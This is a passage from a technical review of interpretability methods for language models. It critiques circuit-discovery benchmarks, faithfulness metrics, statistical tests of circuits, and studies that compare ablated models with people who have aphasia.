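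Two summary scores combine the results across circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of connections kept, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best. If faithfulness is 0.5 for circuits with less than 10% of the connections and 1 for larger ones, the CPR is 0.95 and the CMD is 0.05. If the small circuits scored 1.5 instead, the CMD would still be 0.05 but the CPR would rise to 1.05. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can push faithfulness above 1. The excess raises the CPR but counts as error in the CMD.

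The benchmark also includes one small network trained to contain a known Mary and John circuit. The score there is the ROC-AUC for ranking true connections above false ones. Some of the results were:

| Method | ROC-AUC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on names in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
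| Attribution patching in several steps (two versions) | 0.71 and 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constants | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching each connection separately gave the best result on GPT-2 small and the worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of patching connections separately may poorly predict the effect of patching them together. But the method's score of 0.28 on the known circuit is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and reversing its ranking would score 0.72, so the cause is probably something more systematic than noise.

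Counterfactual values do much better than mean values and optimal constants on GPT-2 small, but no better on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected the advantage, because the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to test the circuits. A low CMD can therefore partly reflect the use of the same ablation type in the search and the test. Results from one small network are not enough to determine which ablation type is best, but the comparison is a reason not to treat faithfulness as a measure of whether a circuit is correct.

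The learned mask evaluates many connections together, but it did no better than the best version of attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect separately. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that multivariate methods are generally more accurate, though its known circuit was not designed to test redundancy.

Researchers have since improved the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a learned mask. This raised the CPR on names in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best attribution method alone. Both values are far above 1, so the circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model did. Their best CMD on the same task, 0.02, only matched the earlier result from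 patching each connection separately. None of the new methods has a reported score on the known circuit. In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* introduced a method with the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

These improvements matter only if the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on four tasks in ordinary language models and ten networks with known circuits. They made circuits of equal size by swapping some parts of a reference circuit for parts outside it. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its output probabilities with the full model's. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often the circuit and the full model gave the same answer.

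With resample ablation throughout, the circuit with fewer matching answers got the better faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. For circuits from four real search methods, the rate was 13.2% to 24.4%. On one task, which involves comparing years, using zero ablation to score faithfulness raised the error rate from 4.4% to 53.4%.

The known circuits are a harder test. When one circuit in a pair was the true one, the circuit that reproduced the model less well scored higher on faithfulness in at most 9.3% of pairs with resample ablation, but in up to 77.2% with zero ablation. In one network, the circuits that zero ablation wrongly ranked higher matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits it ranked lower.

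Geng and colleagues always measured the matching answers with resample ablation, so those answers are not a neutral standard. Some errors under zero ablation therefore show only that the two ablation types give different results. The errors under resample ablation are harder to dismiss, although some may arise because output probabilities and final answers measure different things. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the altered inputs a circuit receives when everything around it is ablated. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of the 100 persistent errors they had chosen, which supports this explanation for those cases.

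### Statistical tests of a circuit

Instead of ranking methods, researchers can test whether a single circuit has the properties that a complete explanation should have. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better than each other.
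- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the score of what remains has no statistical relationship to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection changes the circuit's score more than removing a connection that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits built with Tracr passed all three tests. The other four circuits were found in trained transformers, and none of them passed all three. The circuit that continues repeated sequences passed the tests for independence and minimality, while the one that completes Python documentation passed only the test for minimality. The Mary and John circuit and a circuit for comparing years passed none. Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits were still far from random sets of connections.

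In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good. A poor circuit can therefore pass because the sample is small, while a very large sample can expose a trivial flaw. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that beat the model by 3 on half the prompts and lost by 3 on the other half would pass, even though it was wrong on every prompt. The independence test is the most relevant to backups, because components outside the circuit that still do its job will usually keep the two scores related. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that these components may also be useful for unusual inputs.

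### Variation across samples and settings

A simpler check is to repeat the search on slightly different data and see whether it finds the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that it may not. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that vision transformer circuits for the same class of image had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8 when found from different samples. Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share 75 to 89.

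One team in the 2025 shared task used this kind of variation to improve its circuits. Some connections seemed to help the model in one sample of prompts and hurt it in another, so the team resampled the training prompts many times and dropped the connections whose effects kept changing sign. It also changed how connections were selected. Arad and colleagues report that the resulting method achieved some of the best CMD scores.

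Resampling the prompts addresses only random error. Changing the ablation type, the size of the target or which other components are ablated with it can reveal systematic error. Mahale's different settings, for example, led to different conclusions about which layers matter. But if all the settings share a bias, the results can agree and still be wrong. Zero and mean ablation of single components, for instance, can both miss the same backup component, which compensates for the ablated one.

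### Stroke patients as an outside reference

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, propose using people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, as a standard for judging damaged models. They used data from 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion:

1. For each of 24 language-related regions of the left hemisphere, fit a separate regression that predicts how much of the region is damaged from the proportions of different errors the patient makes.
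2. Add noise to some of the weights in one layer of a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model, and give the model the same tests.
3. Enter the model's errors into the regressions to obtain a predicted lesion.
4. Find the five patients with the most similar errors, average their actual lesions, and correlate the average with the predicted lesion.
5. Compare this correlation with the results for random groups of five patients.

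The correlation was higher for patients with similar errors than for random patients in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions, compared with about half expected by chance. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. The very small p-values exaggerate the strength of the evidence because the test assumes that thousands of versions of one model, all compared with the same patients, are independent.

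A larger problem is that both lesions in the comparison come from the patients. The regressions capture which damage usually accompanies certain errors, and the five matched patients have those errors. An error profile made up without a language model might therefore also beat random patients. Testing made-up profiles would show how much of the result depends on the model. Fridriksson and colleagues found that errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain pathways, but they acknowledge that this division could have come from the patient data used in the regressions.

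Correlated damage can also bias a reference built this way. In the 100-patient example, A1 and A2 cause the deficit and B is only damaged along with them. Among the 40 patients with the deficit, half have damage to A1, half to A2 and all to B. The predicted lesion for a model with the same deficit would therefore be 50% at A1, 50% at A2 and 100% at B. Patients with matching errors would have the same average damage, so the map would pass the test perfectly even though B, which ranks highest, doesn't cause the deficit. Comparing with random stroke patients controls for places that strokes often damage, but not for places that are damaged along with the true cause.

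The test also pools all the model's layers, so it doesn't check whether a map of the layers is right. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest reversing the procedure to find which layers, when disturbed, best reproduce each patient's errors. Two of the team own stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

### Do damaged models resemble patients?

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared the symptoms of lesioned models and people with aphasia directly, without predicting brain lesions. They used five models with about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. In each run, they zeroed between 25% and 100% of one attention or feed-forward (MLP) weight matrix in one layer. Another language model then checked for 21 symptoms in 112,426 outputs and in 6,000 samples of speech from people with aphasia and healthy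 controls.

The human samples and model outputs showed very different symptoms. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the model outputs, while 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the model outputs got stuck in repetition. In a smaller set labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model samples did.

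Much of this difference existed before any ablation. On prompts that asked for connected text, symptoms such as repetition and going off topic averaged 33.4% in damaged models, 32.3% in intact models and 14.2% in people. The comparison therefore partly measures how small models write when they always output the most likely next word. Different symptoms also would not prove an ablation map wrong, because a network may divide up the work of language differently from a brain.

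The comparison between attention and feed-forward ablations avoids this problem, because both start from the same intact model. Feed-forward ablations made the meaning unclear more often than attention ablations did, by 2.72 percentage points. Across all 21 symptoms, the two symptom profiles were 3.73 points apart (the square root of the summed squared differences), with a 95% interval from 2.45 to 5.66. Ablating the whole matrix increased the distance to 8.05 points. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven types of matrix into groups of three and four, separating feed-forward from attention gave the largest difference.

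Roll and colleagues also tried to rule out a difference in ablation strength. They paired feed-forward and attention ablations that changed the model's next-word predictions and final internal state by similar amounts, and the symptom profiles in a typical pair were still 27.2 points apart. Profiles based on 20 prompts also differ by chance, so this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the profiles of two equally strong attention ablations are.

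The check on the ablation type is weak. Replacing the weights with the matrix's overall average gave similar results to zeroing them, but that average was already almost zero. With row or column averages, which were somewhat larger, the contrast between the tested attention and feed-forward matrices looked much less like the one from zeroing.

The difference is also too small to identify individual ablations. Roll and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the symptoms whether an ablation had hit attention or feed-forward weights. Its balanced accuracy on held-out models, families or severity levels was only 55% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.
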